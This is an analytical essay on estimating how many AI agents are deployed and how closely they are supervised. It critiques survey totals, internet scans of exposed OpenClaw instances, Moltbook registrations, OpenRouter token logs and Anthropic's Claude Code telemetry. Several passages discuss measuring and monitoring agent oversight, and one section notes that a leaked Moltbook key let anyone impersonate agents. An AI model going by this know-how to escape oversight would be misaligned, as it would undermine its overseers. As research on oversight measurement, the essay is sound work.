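Apart from the few false positives, labelled traces give a lower bound on the number of projects in which an agent has ever worked. They don't give a lower bound on the number of agents running today, since a signature from March doesn't show whether anyone still uses the agent in October. The number of commits doesn't help much either, because 200 commits could come from one instance in a single night or from 200 different instances.

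It is even harder to tell from these traces how closely people supervise agents. Robbes and colleagues point out that a signed commit may come from a developer who read every line or from one who let the agent work unsupervised. Pull requests are slightly more informative. When a maintainer assigns a task to Copilot's agent, it works alone until it opens a pull request, so nobody approves the individual steps, but a person can still review the result before merging it. Some configuration files also list the actions an agent may take without asking. Counting the most permissive files would give a rough indication of autonomy, but developers can also keep these settings outside the repository.

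### Scanning the internet for OpenClaw

An internet scan can find some running agents. OpenClaw, for example, has a control page that its owner opens in a web browser. By default, the page accepts connections only from the computer running OpenClaw. If the owner changes that setting, or makes a mistake when installing OpenClaw on a rented server, anyone on the internet may be able to reach it.

Companies such as Censys continually contact addresses across the internet and record the responses. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* describes a search of these records for pages titled "Moltbot Control" or "clawdbot Control", after two earlier names for OpenClaw. On 31 January 2026, the search found 21,639 such pages.

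Other counts soon followed. Cruz's *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))* gives a figure from the security firm Bitsight. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* reports a count by SecurityScorecard. SecurityScorecard published that count on 9 February, according to SiliconANGLE's *Tens of thousands of OpenClaw systems exposed by misconfigurations and known exploits* (2026). CyberDesserts' *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (2026) gives a second Censys figure, for late March. *ASTELD* (2026), a paper that proposes a way to classify agents, gives a much larger figure for the same period.

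| Source | Date in 2026 | Exposed instances |
|---|---|---|
| Censys | 31 January | 21,639 |
| Bitsight, via Cruz | 27 January to 8 February | Over 30,000 |
| SecurityScorecard, via Infosecurity Magazine | 9 February | 40,214 |
| Censys, via CyberDesserts | 31 March | 63,070 |
| Reports cited in *ASTELD* | Late March | Over 500,000 |

The first four figures may not be comparable, so their steady rise may not reflect real growth. Bitsight's figure covers 13 days, so it could include machines that ran for only one day. CyberDesserts writes that exposure had fallen sharply since a peak in February, but its own figure is higher than any of the February figures in the table, so that peak presumably comes from a broader count.

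The two figures for late March differ by a factor of eight. Censys counted machines that responded that day and could be identified as OpenClaw from their responses. Counting machines on weaker evidence, or adding up every address seen over several weeks, would give a much higher figure. Either method could explain the 500,000, but *ASTELD* reports that number second-hand, which makes it a poor basis for an estimate.

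All of these scans miss the installations that keep the default setting. eSecurity Planet's *OpenClaw’s Rapid Rise Exposes Thousands of AI Agents to the Public Internet* notes that OpenClaw's documentation recommends a protected tunnel for remote access, so the scans also miss many installations that people use remotely. The scans can't show what share of installations is exposed. The 63,070 found in the March scan would imply a total of about 1.3 million if 5% are exposed, or about 126,000 if half are.

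The exposed share can also change. If security warnings persuade half of the exposed operators to close their control pages, the count will halve even though every agent keeps running. CyberDesserts attributes part of the fall in exposure to such warnings. SecurityScorecard's finding that 63% of the deployments it observed were vulnerable shouldn't be applied to OpenClaw users in general, because people who leave a control page open to the internet are probably less careful than the rest.

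Scans have an advantage over code repositories because they detect software that is running. SiliconANGLE describes OpenClaw as designed to run continuously and act for its users with broad permissions, so these installations are more likely than most to work without approval of each step. But most of the exposed control pages require an access token, according to eSecurity Planet, so a scan can show that the program is running but not whether it has any tasks, how many people use it or when it asks for permission.

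### Registered agents on Moltbook

Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, had 1.5 million registered accounts, but Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* gives evidence against treating that figure as a direct count of agents. On 31 January 2026, the security firm found a key in the website's code that let anyone read and change the site's database. One table listed the agents and another listed about 17,000 human owners, which gives the average of 88 accounts per owner cited in the first section.

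A Moltbook account didn't need an agent behind it. The site didn't limit registrations, so a few lines of code could create a million accounts. A person could also post as an "agent" by sending an ordinary web request. The database contained every account's access tokens, which an outsider could have used to post in any agent's name. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* concludes that such flaws make it easy to impersonate agents and hard to tell who is behind an account.

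A typical owner may have had fewer accounts than the average of 88. If one owner had registered a million, the other 16,999 would have averaged about 29. Some accounts may have had no owner, because each agent's record included a token for claiming it later, and Wiz doesn't report how many people had done so. Counting only the accounts that posted would exclude idle ones but still include people who posed as agents. Wiz therefore could not have worked out how many agents used Moltbook, even with the whole database.

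### How many separate operators

Stars and downloads reveal almost nothing about operators, because people can star or download a project without running an agent. The other traces come a little closer:

| Trace | Number | Closest unit to an operator | Average for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents' pull requests (Li and colleagues) | 932,791 | 72,189 developers | 13 |
| Exposed OpenClaw instances (Infosecurity Magazine) | 40,214 | 28,663 network addresses | 1.4 |
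| Moltbook accounts (Wiz) | 1.5 million | About 17,000 owners | 88 |

The 72,189 developers are the best evidence of many separate operators, because each is linked to identifiable work by an agent. But fifty programmers may work for the same employer, and one person can have several GitHub accounts. Network addresses are less reliable, since one operator can rent a dozen servers and a hosting company may run many customers' agents behind a single address. An owner on Moltbook may never have run an agent.

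The number of projects with agent traces is a poor measure of the number of operators. In the newer projects studied by Robbes and colleagues, one developer had 110 repositories with traces of coding agents. Microsoft, which employs thousands of programmers, had only 52 repositories of any kind in that sample.

The three groups in the table also cannot be added together to get a total. A hobbyist who uses Codex, runs OpenClaw on a rented server and joined Moltbook could be counted three times, and the insurer would be missed because its code is private and its network is internal.

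## Asking organisations how many agents they run

By surveying managers, researchers can count private agents, such as the insurer's, that don't appear in public code or internet scans. A survey works only if the managers know how many agents their organisation runs and mean the same thing by "agent" as the researcher does.

### From a questionnaire to a national total

Most surveys ask technology executives, because one executive can answer for a whole company. A chief technology officer probably knows which agent platforms the company pays for, but may not know which agents the marketing department built on them last month.

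The wording matters just as much. If a survey doesn't specify products, deployments or instances, it will average answers about all three.

Some questions are also much harder to answer than others. Most executives can say whether their company uses any agents, but their answers only show what share of companies use them. To say how many agents the company has deployed, an executive needs a list of them, and to say what share act without approval, they also need to know how each one is configured. Executives without these records have to guess.

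To get from the answers to a total for the economy, the researcher groups firms by size and adds up the groups:

total = sum over size groups of (firms in the group × average agents per firm in the group)

Grouping firms by size matters because large firms often have more agents and may be more likely to take part. Suppose a country has 900 smaller firms with 10 agents each and 100 large firms with 200 each, for a total of 29,000 agents. If half of the respondents work for large firms, the plain average of their answers is 105. Multiplying that by 1,000 firms gives 105,000 agents, more than three times the true number. The averages must also include firms that have no agents.

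### Where 7,239,650 comes from

In June 2026, Gravitee published a total of 7,239,650 agents in US and UK businesses, based on a poll of 750 chief technology officers and vice-presidents of engineering. Gravitee doesn't explain in its press releases how it scaled up the answers. CSO Online's *1.5 million AI agents are at risk of going rogue* (2026) describes the method behind Gravitee's earlier total of about three million, from a December 2025 poll. Gravitee multiplied an average of 36.9 agents per firm by the number of firms with at least 250 employees (8,250 in the UK and 77,000 in the US), which gives 3,145,725.

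The June figures fit the same method. Mitchell (2026), in *Gravitee launches Gamma as UK AI agents top 713,130*, gives the UK part of the total, which leaves 6,526,520 for the US:

8,250 × 86.44 = 713,130

77,000 × 84.76 = 6,526,520

Both averages come out at exactly two decimal places. If Gravitee had used a different method, the chance of that happening for both countries would be less than one in 60,000.

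The average respondent therefore reported about 85 agents, and all 750 together reported about 64,000. The rest of the 7.2 million comes from multiplication. Press coverage obscured this. In *Millions of AI agents are running unsupervised, survey warns*, Mitchell (2026) wrote that respondents "reported" 7,239,650 agents, 113 times the number they actually reported.

The total also depends on the number of firms. The UK figure of 8,250 matches a government release, *Business population estimates for the UK and regions 2024* (2024). *Business population estimates for the UK and regions 2025* (2025) lists 8,335 large businesses, which would add only about 7,300 agents. The US figure is more doubtful. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Number of companies, by company size and industry* lists 32,745 US companies with at least 250 employees in 2020, less than half of Gravitee's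 77,000. The two counts may cover different kinds of organisation, but if the lower one is right for this purpose, the total falls to about 3.5 million agents with the same survey answers.

Gravitee doesn't publish the spread of the answers either, so nobody outside the company can calculate the margin of error. Suppose that the US answers had a standard deviation of 170, twice their average, which is plausible if most firms run a few dozen agents and a few run hundreds. With 500 US respondents, as in the December poll, the 95% margin on the average would be

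1.96 × 170 / √500 ≈ 15 agents

Across 77,000 firms, that margin is about 1.15 million agents in either direction. Even if the standard deviation were only as large as the average, the margin would be about 570,000, so giving the total to the last unit is meaningless. Both margins also assume that Gravitee drew its respondents at random.

A single misunderstanding can also shift the total. If the insurer were one of the 500 US firms and its executive reported 600 instances instead of 40 deployments, the national total would rise by about 86,000. Reporting 90,000 monthly sessions would raise it by almost 14 million. An analyst would probably notice and remove the 90,000, but 600 would look unremarkable.

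Some of the errors lower the total. It leaves out smaller firms, and the UK alone had 5.45 million private businesses with fewer than 50 employees at the start of 2024. If one in ten of them ran a single agent, they would add 545,000 to the 713,130 that Gravitee attributes to large UK firms.

### A third of them "fully autonomous"

The figure of 2,445,553 fully autonomous agents is 33.78% of the total. Gravitee doesn't explain how it calculated that share, but for the December poll, CSO Online reported a "mean percentage" of unmonitored agents, which suggests that Gravitee averaged the firms' percentages. Applying such an average to the total gives a wrong count if firms with many agents supervise them differently from firms with few. For example, if one firm has 10 agents, 60% of them autonomous, and another has 190, 10% of them autonomous, the average share is 35%. Applying that share to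 all 200 agents gives 70 autonomous agents, but the two firms actually have 25.

It is also unclear what the respondents counted as an agent. Gravitee describes fully autonomous agents as able to make decisions and act without approvals, which is close to L5. But its *New data shows 7 million AI agents already at large* (2026), published three weeks earlier, describes AI agents in general as "digital workers" that carry out complex tasks "without human interference". By that description, all 7.2 million would be autonomous. Executives who understood the word that way would have left out supervised assistants, which others may have included.

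Gravitee's claim that the number of agents is doubling every six months is based on two polls. The June figures are consistent with the same numbers of firms as the earlier total, so the increase comes from the average answer, which rose from 36.9 to about 85. Some of that is probably real growth, but the second poll may also have reached larger firms, or executives may have started to call more of their software "agents". Distinguishing a steady doubling from a single jump would require at least a third poll.

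Gravitee announced the total on the same day as Gamma, its new product for managing agents, so it has a commercial interest in a high number. The method is weak regardless of who uses it.

### How far the averages differ

Other software companies publish much lower averages. Salesforce, whose Agentforce platform lets businesses build agents, calculates its average from its own customer records. The average business in these records had 5 agents in February 2025 and 13 in April 2026, according to OODAloop's *Agentic AI workforce is more than doubling year on year, says Salesforce*.

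The average of 13 covers only businesses that had activated agents in production in every month of the period (Salesforce, 2026). It excludes businesses, including Salesforce customers, that never tried agents, gave up on them, or started later. It also omits any agents that the included businesses run on other companies' platforms.

These records show more about what the agents do than a poll of executives can. Retail agents averaged only one or two actions for most of the year, so many of them might fail the generality test in the AI Agent Index. Customer service agents passed 32% of conversations to a person. The number of tasks agents completed grew by 15% a month, while the number of agents per business grew by about 7%, so a count of deployments would understate how fast the agents' work was growing.

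Salesforce also commissioned a survey of 1,050 IT leaders in several countries, which it says ran in October and November 2025. CIO Dive reports an average of 12 agents per enterprise, compared with 36.9 in Gravitee's survey weeks later. Jitterbit, another software vendor, surveyed more than 1,500 IT decision-makers and reports an average of 28, apparently among businesses that already had agents.

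The last column of the table shows each average multiplied by Gravitee's 85,250 firms. Most of these averages come from other groups of businesses, so the column shows only how much the total depends on the choice of survey.

| Source of the average | Who is included | Date | Agents per organisation | Multiplied by 85,250 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salesforce survey, via CIO Dive | Enterprises in several countries | October to November 2025 | 12 | 1.0 million |
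| Salesforce records, via OODAloop | Customers with active agents every month | April 2026 | 13 | 1.1 million |
| Jitterbit | Businesses with agents | 2026 report | 28 | 2.4 million |
| Gravitee, via CSO Online | Large US and UK firms | December 2025 | 36.9 | 3.1 million |
| Gravitee | Large US and UK firms | June 2026 | About 85 | 7.2 million |

Scaling up an average taken among firms that have agents also requires counting the firms without agents as zeros. Digital Applied (2026), a marketing blog, cites a Gartner survey of chief information officers in which 17% of organisations had deployed agents. If that share applied to the 85,250 firms, Jitterbit's average would imply about 406,000 agents instead of 2.4 million.

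Digital Applied also relays a November 2025 finding from the consulting firm McKinsey that no more than 10% of organisations were scaling agents in any single business function, such as IT or marketing. The share scaling agents in at least one function could be much higher, since one company may do so in IT and another in customer service. The number of agents can't be worked out from the share of companies either, because a few heavy users could run most of them.

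These calculations take the number of firms from official statistics. A national statistics office could improve on the vendors' polls by asking about agents itself, because it can draw its sample from a business register and knows the size of each firm. It would have to ask about agents separately from AI in general, because otherwise a company whose staff use a chatbot to draft emails would give the same answer as one with 40 agents.

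### Ten steps before a person intervenes

The people who build agents should know how closely staff supervise each one, even though executives may not. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 20 development teams and 306 valid responses to an online survey. Its best-known finding is that 68% of deployed agents take at most ten steps before a person intervenes; 47% take fewer than five.

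The 68% figure is based on far fewer than 306 systems. Only 86 of the responses were explicitly about an agent in production or in a pilot, and the question about steps had 60 answers because every question was optional. The 68% therefore represents about 41 systems. Even a random sample of 60 would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points.

Pan and colleagues didn't sample at random. They distributed the survey through conferences on agents, online courses, LinkedIn, Discord and X. For the interviews, they started with teams they knew at large technology companies and then widened the search. They expect the survey respondents also come disproportionately from their own professional networks, and they present the study as a record of leading practice rather than of all agents.

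Each system also counts once, however many people use it. About 43% of the deployed systems served hundreds of users, while 26% served between tens of thousands and more than a million a day. If the systems with the most users also take the most steps without human intervention, most sessions could exceed ten steps even though most systems take ten or fewer.

In 16 of the 20 cases covered by the interviews, the developers kept the agent under control by fixing the main sequence of tasks in advance. One agent, which helps clinicians get approval from insurers, always looks up the patient's coverage, reviews the medical need and then identifies risks. It decides only how to do each task. Some of these systems might not count as agents under Anthropic's definition, which requires the model to direct its own process. Only one team let its agent explore freely, and it did so in an isolated environment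 with automated checks.

These results and Gravitee's measure different things, although the figures are similar. If 68% of agents stop for a person within ten steps, 32% go further, which is close to the third that Gravitee calls fully autonomous. But the number of steps measures how long an agent works between contacts with a person, and an agent can do a lot of harm in a few steps. One that reads a claim, checks the policy and pays the customer needs only three, while a coding agent might take 200 steps and then wait for permission to publish its work.

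The interviews are stronger evidence against widespread full autonomy than the step count is. Teams described giving agents read-only access, requiring approval at critical points, and having experts check the results. They limited autonomy because they couldn't otherwise make the agents reliable enough. However, data collection ended seven months before Gravitee published its June total, and companies may have relaxed these limits as models improved.

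An older survey also makes Gravitee's figure look high. In May and June 2025, Gartner (2025) asked 360 IT application leaders, also at organisations with at least 250 employees, about agents that need no human oversight. Only 15% were considering, piloting or deploying them, so the share that had deployed any must have been lower. Gravitee's figures imply an average of 29 such agents per firm a year later. If 15% of firms had them by then, those firms would have to average about 190 each. Adoption may well have spread since Gartner's survey, but Gravitee could settle the question by publishing the share of its respondents that reported having none.

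### Taking inventory inside a firm

An executive's answer is only as accurate as the company's records. Manish Jain of Info-Tech Research Group, an advisory firm, told CSO Online that many organisations don't know how many agents they have or where they run. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, also found that many lack real-time inventories. In the June poll, Gravitee found that only 7% of organisations had named one person accountable for their agents, so in most firms it may be unclear who should keep the list.

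Poor records make questions about unmonitored agents especially hard to answer. According to Gravitee's *AI agents blamed for security incidents at 9 in 10 healthcare firms* (2026), 47.21% of agents in financial services were unmonitored in the December poll. A bank can't know this share without counting the agents it doesn't monitor. The published figures are also hard to reconcile. CSO Online gives the overall share as 53%, but the shares for all five industries in Gravitee's release are between 42% and just over 50%. The headline figure of 1.5 million unmonitored agents is about 48% of the total, so someone may have swapped the monitored and unmonitored shares.

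A firm that wants a proper inventory has to combine several kinds of record, because each finds different agents:

| Record | What it can reveal | Why its count may be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Platform consoles | Agents that staff have set up on a company platform such as Copilot Studio | Each console covers one platform and may still list tests and retired agents |
| Identity systems | Accounts and keys that software uses to log in | Several agents may share a key, or an agent may use an employee's login |
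| Expense records | Subscriptions and bills from AI providers | One bill can cover any number of agents, and free tools have no bill |
| Network logs | Connections from company machines to AI providers | Ordinary chatbot use can look similar, and agents hosted by a supplier may not appear |

Identity systems would be the most useful of these if every agent had its own account. But Cloud Security Alliance's *Securing Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), a survey report commissioned by the identity company Strata, points out that most such systems were built for people. MCPProxy's *85.6% of Your Deployed Agents Don't Have Full IT Approval* (2026), a software vendor's blog post, relays a Gravitee finding that agents share keys in 45.6% of organisations. (The post's title applies the 85.6% to agents, but its text applies it to organisations, and an organisation can lack full approval for just one agent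 out of fifty.) Some vendors, including Gravitee, now sell products that give each agent its own identity.

The agents that staff build for themselves are the easiest to miss. Jain notes that many come from informal experiments and from approved tools that need little or no programming. Suppose a claims handler uses such a tool to make an agent that reads incoming emails and updates a spreadsheet. If the agent runs under her login and the company already pays for the tool, it adds no new account or bill, and the identity system records its activity as hers.

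Retired agents cause the opposite error, an overcount. An agent can stay on a console after its project ends, because deleting it takes effort and keeping it may cost nothing. If the person who built it has left, nobody may know whether it is safe to remove. The date of its last run helps, but an agent used only to prepare the annual accounts will look abandoned between runs.

These two errors can offset each other and so go unnoticed. Suppose the insurer's consoles list 45 agents, 15 of them retired, and staff have built another 10 that no console shows. The listed total is only 5 more than the true number of 40, although the list is wrong about 25 agents. To check the list, the firm would have to confirm each entry's owner, purpose and last run, then search its other records for agents that aren't listed.

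Financial firms have started to discuss this problem in public. In *Who's counting the agent army?*, a November column in the trade publication WatersTechnology, Wong (2026) warns that the number of agents is growing faster than the controls to manage them, while firms struggle to measure the return on their investment. To control its agents, a bank needs an inventory that records the owner, permissions and approval settings of each deployment. To calculate the return, it also needs to know how often each agent runs, what it costs and how much work it saves, because a count of deployments includes agents that nobody has used for months.

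## Using AI providers' own logs

A bank that doesn't know how often its agents run could ask the company that supplies their model. An agent calls its language model at every step, so the provider receives a request each time the agent chooses a tool or reads a result. If the provider also makes the agent, its logs can show when the user approved an action or interrupted the agent, and how long the agent worked in between. Engineers call these usage records telemetry.

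Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses logs from Claude Code and from the company's public API. Anthropic can follow a Claude Code session from start to finish because Claude Code is its own product. The API receives requests from agents that thousands of customers have built, and Anthropic has no reliable way to tell which of those requests belong to the same run.

| What one wants to know | Claude Code | Anthropic's public API |
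|---|---|---|
| Which tools the agent calls | Yes | Yes |
| How long it works before it stops | Yes | No |
| Whether a person approves its actions | Yes | Only as far as the text of a request suggests |
| When the user interrupts | Yes | No |
| How many sessions run at once | Yes | No, only how many requests arrive |

If the hypothetical insurer built its 600 instances on the API, Anthropic would see a stream of requests and couldn't tell 600 slow agents from 300 fast ones.

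### How OpenRouter separates agents from people

OpenRouter is a gateway that gives software developers access to hundreds of models through one account. A customer's program identifies itself with an API key, which works like a password. Every month OpenRouter labels each key as agentic, human or mixed. The label comes from a weighted score of seven signals, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode*. OpenRouter's *Cache is Crucial* (2026) names three of them: how often the key calls tools, how many turns its conversations have, and how quickly its requests follow one another.

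Speed helps distinguish agents from people, since nobody types forty requests a minute. It is less useful for distinguishing agents from ordinary programs, which are also fast. The invoice program from the first section, which sends every invoice through the same five steps, might be mistaken for an agent if it called tools along the way. The three signals also don't measure whether a user approves the agent's actions, since a coding agent makes many tool calls even when its user checks every edit.

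OpenRouter measures usage in tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write. Agentic keys overtook human keys on 6 February 2026, and by August agentic keys used 7.3 trillion tokens and human keys 1.4 trillion. These must be daily averages rather than weekly totals, because SaaStr's *Agents just passed humans in token usage* put OpenRouter's whole traffic at around 28 trillion tokens a week in June, and traffic was rising quickly. OnlyCFO's *The Current State of AI Tokenomics* gives 164 trillion tokens a week for late September, with about 131 trillion from agents, seven times as many as people used.

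EconoTimes' *Agentic-Labeled Keys Accounted for 76% of OpenRouter's October Token Volume* (2026) puts the agentic share a year earlier at 8%. The article notes that these are shares of tokens, not keys. The number of agentic keys would be a poor count of agents anyway, because all of a firm's agents can share one key and a hobbyist may create a new key for every experiment. Each key also gets a single label, so a small change in a key's score can move a large customer's entire traffic from "mixed" to "agentic".

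OpenRouter handles roughly 1% of the world's model use, according to an estimate cited by SaaStr. Its traffic excludes chats in the ChatGPT app, and OpenAI claims 1.2 billion weekly users. The February crossover, when agents overtook people on OpenRouter, therefore doesn't show whether or when the same happened elsewhere.

### Tokens that agents read again

Agents use so many tokens partly because they keep rereading the same text. At each step, an agent sends the model its whole context again, including its instructions, the descriptions of its tools, the files it has read and the results so far. Suppose that this context starts at 10,000 tokens and grows by 1,000 with each later step. Over 20 steps, the agent sends

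20 × 10,000 + 1,000 × (0 + 1 + ... + 19) = 390,000 tokens

Only 29,000 of these tokens are new, and the other 93% are repeats. A task with twice as many steps (40) would take three times as many tokens (1,180,000).

Providers store the repeated text in a cache so that they don't have to process it from scratch. In August, more than 85% of agents' tokens on OpenRouter came from the cache, according to a newsletter from the investment firm a16z, which PPC Land's *Agents burn 5x more tokens than humans as Zapier traffic drops* summarises. Without them, the agents' daily total falls to at most

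7.3 × 0.15 ≈ 1.1 trillion tokens

The agents' 1.1 trillion uncached tokens a day are below the human total of 1.4 trillion, but some human tokens are cached as well. OpenRouter reports that new prompt tokens are still the majority of human usage and that the models' output makes up about 12%, which leaves less than 38% for cached text. If this September split also held in August, people used between 0.9 and 1.4 trillion uncached tokens a day. The agents' figure falls within that range, so their fivefold lead disappears when cached tokens are excluded.

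The same calculation for the last week of September gives a similar result, even though agents' lead in total tokens had grown by then.

| Trillions of tokens per day | Agentic keys | Human keys | Agents' multiple of human use |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tokens | 18.7 | 2.7 | 7 |
| Without cached tokens | About 2 | 1.7 to 2.7 | 0.7 to 1.2 |
| Output and reasoning only | About 0.2 | About 0.3 | 0.6 |

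Measured by what the models wrote, people were still ahead.

Excluding cached tokens also lowers the growth rate. Heffernan's *Industrialising Intelligence* cites a figure from the investment firm Menlo Ventures that agents' tokens grew 37-fold after early February. Over roughly the same period, the uncached share of those tokens fell from about 40% to little more than 10%, so uncached tokens grew only nine- or tenfold. Part of that fall came from providers getting better at caching, which moves repeated text out of the uncached total, so new material may have grown somewhat faster than uncached tokens did. Both a16z and Menlo Ventures have invested in OpenRouter and have an interest in the larger figures.

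Heffernan argues that rereading is real demand, since people would never generate it at this volume. He is right for the purpose of planning data centres, because cached text still takes up scarce memory. But token volume is much less useful for counting agents, because one agent with a long task can use more tokens than ten with short ones.

Exame's *Agentes de IA já consomem 5 vezes mais tokens que humanos* (2026) warns against concluding that there are five agents for every person. It cites Anthropic's estimates from June 2025 that an agent uses about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and a multi-agent system about 15 times as many. Dividing August's token ratio of 5.2 by these multiples gives 1.3 agent tasks per chat for single agents, or 0.35 for multi-agent systems. Both results would be lower if agent tasks have grown longer since mid-2025.

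A few heavy users can also drive the totals. In OpenAI data reported by PPC Land, the top tenth of business customers increased their output tokens more than seventeenfold after April 2025, while output at the typical firm roughly doubled. A national token count could therefore rise steeply even if few additional firms started running agents.

### Token use at weekends

Ramp, a company that issues corporate payment cards, looked for unsupervised agents by examining when businesses use tokens. Its economists reasoned that such agents would also work at weekends, so Sunday's share of token use should be rising. Freedom Bunker's *First Jevons Broke, Now The Agents Are Missing* (2026) reports that this share fell from 9.8% in the last quarter of 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026. Sunday's share of ordinary card transactions was 6.5%. Ramp concluded that employees still start and supervise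 most AI use during working hours.

A simple model shows what these figures would imply. If a share *a* of all tokens came from agents that ran equally on every day of the week, and the rest followed card spending, Sunday's share would be

14.3% × a + 6.5% × (1 − a)

This gives a value for *a* of 42% for late 2025 and slightly less than zero for the third quarter of 2026. The drop probably comes from a change in Ramp's customers or their projects, perhaps because early enthusiasts did more of their coding on Sundays. Programmers were adopting agents quickly, so it is hard to believe that round-the-clock agents did two fifths of the work and then disappeared within a year.

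The timing is good evidence that businesses don't run agents heavily on weekends, but weaker evidence that people supervise them. If the insurer's claims-sorting agent starts whenever a claim arrives, and most claims arrive on weekdays, it will use most of its tokens on weekdays even though nobody approves its steps.

### How long Claude Code works alone

Session logs measure supervision more directly. Anthropic recorded the length of each Claude Code turn, which begins when the agent starts working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and barely changed over several months. But the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026.

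The rise was smooth and didn't jump when Anthropic released new models, so better models can't be the whole explanation. Anthropic suggests that experienced users came to trust the tool and gave it more ambitious tasks. After mid-January the longest turns became somewhat shorter again. The number of users doubled between January and mid-February, and the new users may have brought smaller jobs. People returning from holiday projects to office work may also have given the tool smaller jobs.

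Turn length is a flawed measure of autonomy because a faster model, or an agent that divides the job among several subagents, finishes the same task sooner and so appears less autonomous. Anthropic acknowledges both problems. The published measurements also cover only interactive sessions, so they probably leave out scheduled jobs that run with nobody present, which are the clearest cases of unsupervised work.

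The approval records don't depend on speed. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval, instead of the default of approving each action, in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

Experienced users also interrupted more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with about 10 sessions. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from checking every step in advance, which leaves little reason to interrupt, to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. It also notes that experienced users may have harder tasks, which would produce more interruptions without closer attention.

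The interruption rates look low because they are per turn. In a session of 20 turns, if interruptions were independent of one another, the chance of at least one would be

1 − 0.91²⁰ ≈ 85%

for an experienced user and 64% for a newcomer. But an uninterrupted turn could mean that the user watched closely and saw nothing wrong, or that she had gone to lunch. A log of clicks can't distinguish between them.

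Claude Code also stops on its own to ask questions, and on complex tasks it does so more often than users interrupt it. It stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches (35% of these stops), while 11% were to get approval or confirmation before acting. Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

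None of these figures is a number of agents. Little's law would give the average number of instances at work, but it needs the turns started per hour and their mean length, and the post includes neither figure. A later report from Anthropic allows a rough attempt. It analyses about 400,000 interactive sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026, and separately states that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. If that average held for the people in the sample, and each had one instance working throughout those hours, then

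235,000 × 20 / 168 ≈ 28,000

instances would be running at an average moment. The real number for this group could be lower, because some of the 20 hours presumably goes on reading and typing, or higher if people run several instances at once. The sample may also include only some of Claude Code's users.

### Judging single tool calls

Anthropic can't measure turns or interruptions on its public API, so it studied individual tool calls there. It took a random sample of 998,481 calls and had Claude judge each one from the surrounding text. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the calls, and 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible.

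The remaining 27% isn't directly comparable to Gravitee's claim that a third of business agents are fully autonomous, because Anthropic counted tool calls, which gives more weight to agents that make many of them. In manual checks, Claude was nearly always right when it found no human involvement, but it sometimes saw involvement where there was none, for instance because a request contained a message that a person had written earlier. These errors make 27% too low. But an agent that seems to act alone may pass its work to a human reviewer whom Anthropic can't see, which would make 27% too high as a measure of work that nobody checks.

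People were involved in 87% of the calls on the simplest tasks and 67% of those on complex ones. This fits Pan and colleagues' finding that most deployed agents take at most ten steps before a person intervenes, since checking each step becomes less practical as tasks get longer. A study of simple tasks would therefore underestimate how often agents work alone.

Anthropic also had Claude score the autonomy and risk of agents' actions from 1 to 10. Automated checks that a computer system is still running scored 8.0 for autonomy but 1.1 for risk, while moving reactive chemicals in laboratories scored 2.9 for autonomy and 4.8 for risk. Some of the riskiest actions may not have been real. For example, Anthropic can't tell whether a cryptocurrency trade went through, and it believes many apparent data thefts were security tests.

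Nearly half of the tool calls were for software engineering, so the results may not apply to agents in other fields. Yang and colleagues (2025) analysed Perplexity's usage data and found that productivity and learning tasks dominate, according to Anthropic's summary. Perplexity's Comet browser would be a good product in which to measure supervision, because Staufer and colleagues place browser agents at L4 to L5. Measuring it would require data on how often users stop the browser or take over, which a breakdown by type of task doesn't provide.

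### Agents inside AI laboratories

AI developers also run agents for their own research and programming. Anthropic's September 2026 post *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports about 30,000 agents running at once on one internal platform. That is about three quarters of the number of exposed OpenClaw copies that SecurityScorecard found across the internet in February.

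No external method would detect these 30,000 agents. They can use Anthropic's models on Anthropic's own machines, so they don't need a customer's API key. A survey would include them only if Anthropic took part and counted them.

Google's internal use also appears to be large. Heffernan reports that the company's internal use of AI developer tools on Antigravity, its platform for agents, rose from half a trillion tokens a day in March 2026 to more than three trillion in May. OpenRouter's customers used about four trillion a day in June. The two figures may reflect different ways of counting cached tokens, but they suggest that one company's internal agents can use almost as many tokens as a public platform's customers worldwide.

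Laboratories can also start many agents for a single experiment. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 agents took part in one OpenAI evaluation in July. They would barely raise a monthly average if they ran for only a few days.

### Where the logs stop

Logs are the best available evidence of how much autonomy people give a particular product. Unlike catalogues and download counts, they show how often users turn approvals off. That advantage becomes much smaller when someone tries to combine data from several companies.

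Anthropic and OpenRouter define agents differently. Anthropic counts any AI system with tools that let it take actions, while OpenRouter classifies a key by its behaviour over a month. A chatbot that looks up the weather once would be an agent under Anthropic's definition but might well count as human use under OpenRouter's. The logs also overlap. When a developer reaches Claude through OpenRouter, both companies may record the same request, and an agent that uses models from two providers appears in the records of both. Adding up the totals would count these agents twice.

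Other agents don't appear in any provider's logs. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own hardware without sending requests to its developer. OnlyCFO reports that open-weight models account for about 60% of OpenRouter's weekly tokens but only 26% of spending. This use is visible because OpenRouter passes the requests to companies that host the models. The amount of use on private hardware is unknown. It may include some of the agents that regulators most want to see, since operators with something to hide have good reason to avoid providers that keep records.

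For agents like these, inspecting the code may be the only option. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* proposes scoring the orchestration code, the program built around the model to run the agent, without running the agent. This is cheaper than observing the agent at work and avoids the risk of it doing damage during the test. But a reviewer needs access to the code, and could find that a program has an automatic approval mode but not how many people use it.

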